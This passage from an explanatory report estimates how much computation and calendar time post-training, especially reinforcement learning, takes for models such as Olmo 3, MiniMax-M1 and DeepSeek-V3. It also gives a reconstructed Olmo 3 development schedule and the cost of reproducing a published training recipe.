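| EngGPT2 | All post-training | 4,000 | 1.6% | about 10 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Additional reinforcement learning | 113,000 | 8% | 21 |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning | 258,000 | about 13%, not counting the model it started from | 21 |

MiniMax built M1 from an existing model, which it first pre-trained on another 7.5 trillion tokens. The 13 per cent is an estimate based on this extra pre-training running at DeepSeek-V3's speed per chip. It leaves out the existing model's original training, so the share of all training is lower. DeepSeek-V3's share is low partly because the model learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1 models, whose own training is not included in the 5,000 hours. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI could only assume that the additional training took between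 1 and 30 per cent of the base model's computation.

Reinforcement learning is slow because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, and it writes one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. In pre-training, the text already exists, so chips can work on all the tokens of a passage at once. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a study of small models on four chips, found reinforcement learning the most expensive stage because the model had to write several answers to each prompt at every training step.

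Suppose the longest attempt in each step is 30,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. That attempt then takes ten minutes. If the software waits for it before adjusting the parameters, 1,000 steps take about seven days. More chips can produce more attempts at the same time, but they do little to shorten the longest one. Tasks that involve running programs or using websites add delays.

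Developers can start new attempts before the slowest ones finish, although the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. Better methods and software made the Olmo team's reinforcement learning four times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. A single model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists would give each token. The specialists can train at the same time, so adding a field need not add weeks, but the final stage can't start until they all finish.

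Developers may also have to repeat stages. The Olmo 3 team trained four versions on worked examples, each with a different learning rate, which took 36 hours, and spent another 12 hours evaluating and merging them. A second stage, on pairs of better and worse answers, needed 18 hours of training but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one day lost to similar problems.

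### Olmo 3 from start to release

Olmo 3 has one of the best-documented schedules. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed it, released its previous large model on 13 March 2025, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025). That date is a reasonable stand-in for the start of the Olmo 3 project, although some work may have begun earlier. Ai2 had released Olmo 3 by 20 November, when Kellogg discussed it in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), and the 32-billion-parameter base model is labelled November. Counting back 9 days for post-training and 47 for pre-training puts the start of the final run in the second half of September.

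| Dates in 2025 | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March to late September | about 27 weeks | Collecting text, building tests, experiments on small models |
| Late September to early November | 47 days | Pre-training, including later stages on selected text and long documents |
| Early November to 20 November | 9 days, plus any time before release | Post-training and evaluation |
| 20 November to 12 December | about 3 weeks | More reinforcement learning, released as Olmo 3.1 |

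Pre-training and post-training took eight of the 36 weeks between the two releases. *Olmo 3* gives the lengths of these stages, but the dates within the 36 weeks are estimates. The team developed its methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied them to the larger model. The team notes that substantial changes to the method could have made the schedule much longer. Ai2 resumed the reinforcement learning after the launch and announced the improved model on 12 December.

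Months can pass between the end of a frontier model's training run and its release. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training probably ran from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model at the end of February 2025.

### Repeating a known recipe

A company that copies a finished model can skip most of the earlier work. Ai2 published Olmo 3's training text, software and intermediate versions, so another developer could repeat the final run in eight weeks for about $2.75 million. Pre-training would take just over four days on 10,240 H100s if the chips stayed as efficient as they were on the smaller cluster. Because the best settings are already known, one pass through post-training would take about another week.

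Denain and Wu list several ways that developers following the leaders can save on experiments, even when the leaders keep their methods secret. Ideas spread through papers and rumours, companies can train on leading models' answers or study their behaviour, and they can narrow their search once they know something is possible. Followers can therefore be expected to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax did, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to test the idea.

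Developers can reproduce an existing model by copying its recipe, but a much larger model needs new experiments. Nobody has published a recipe for training on 400 trillion tokens, or for a run that uses the whole of the largest data centre for four weeks. If final runs made up the same share of spending as at OpenAI in 2024, a $2 billion run would be part of a research programme that spends about $21 billion on computation. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, but that also has to cover serving its customers.
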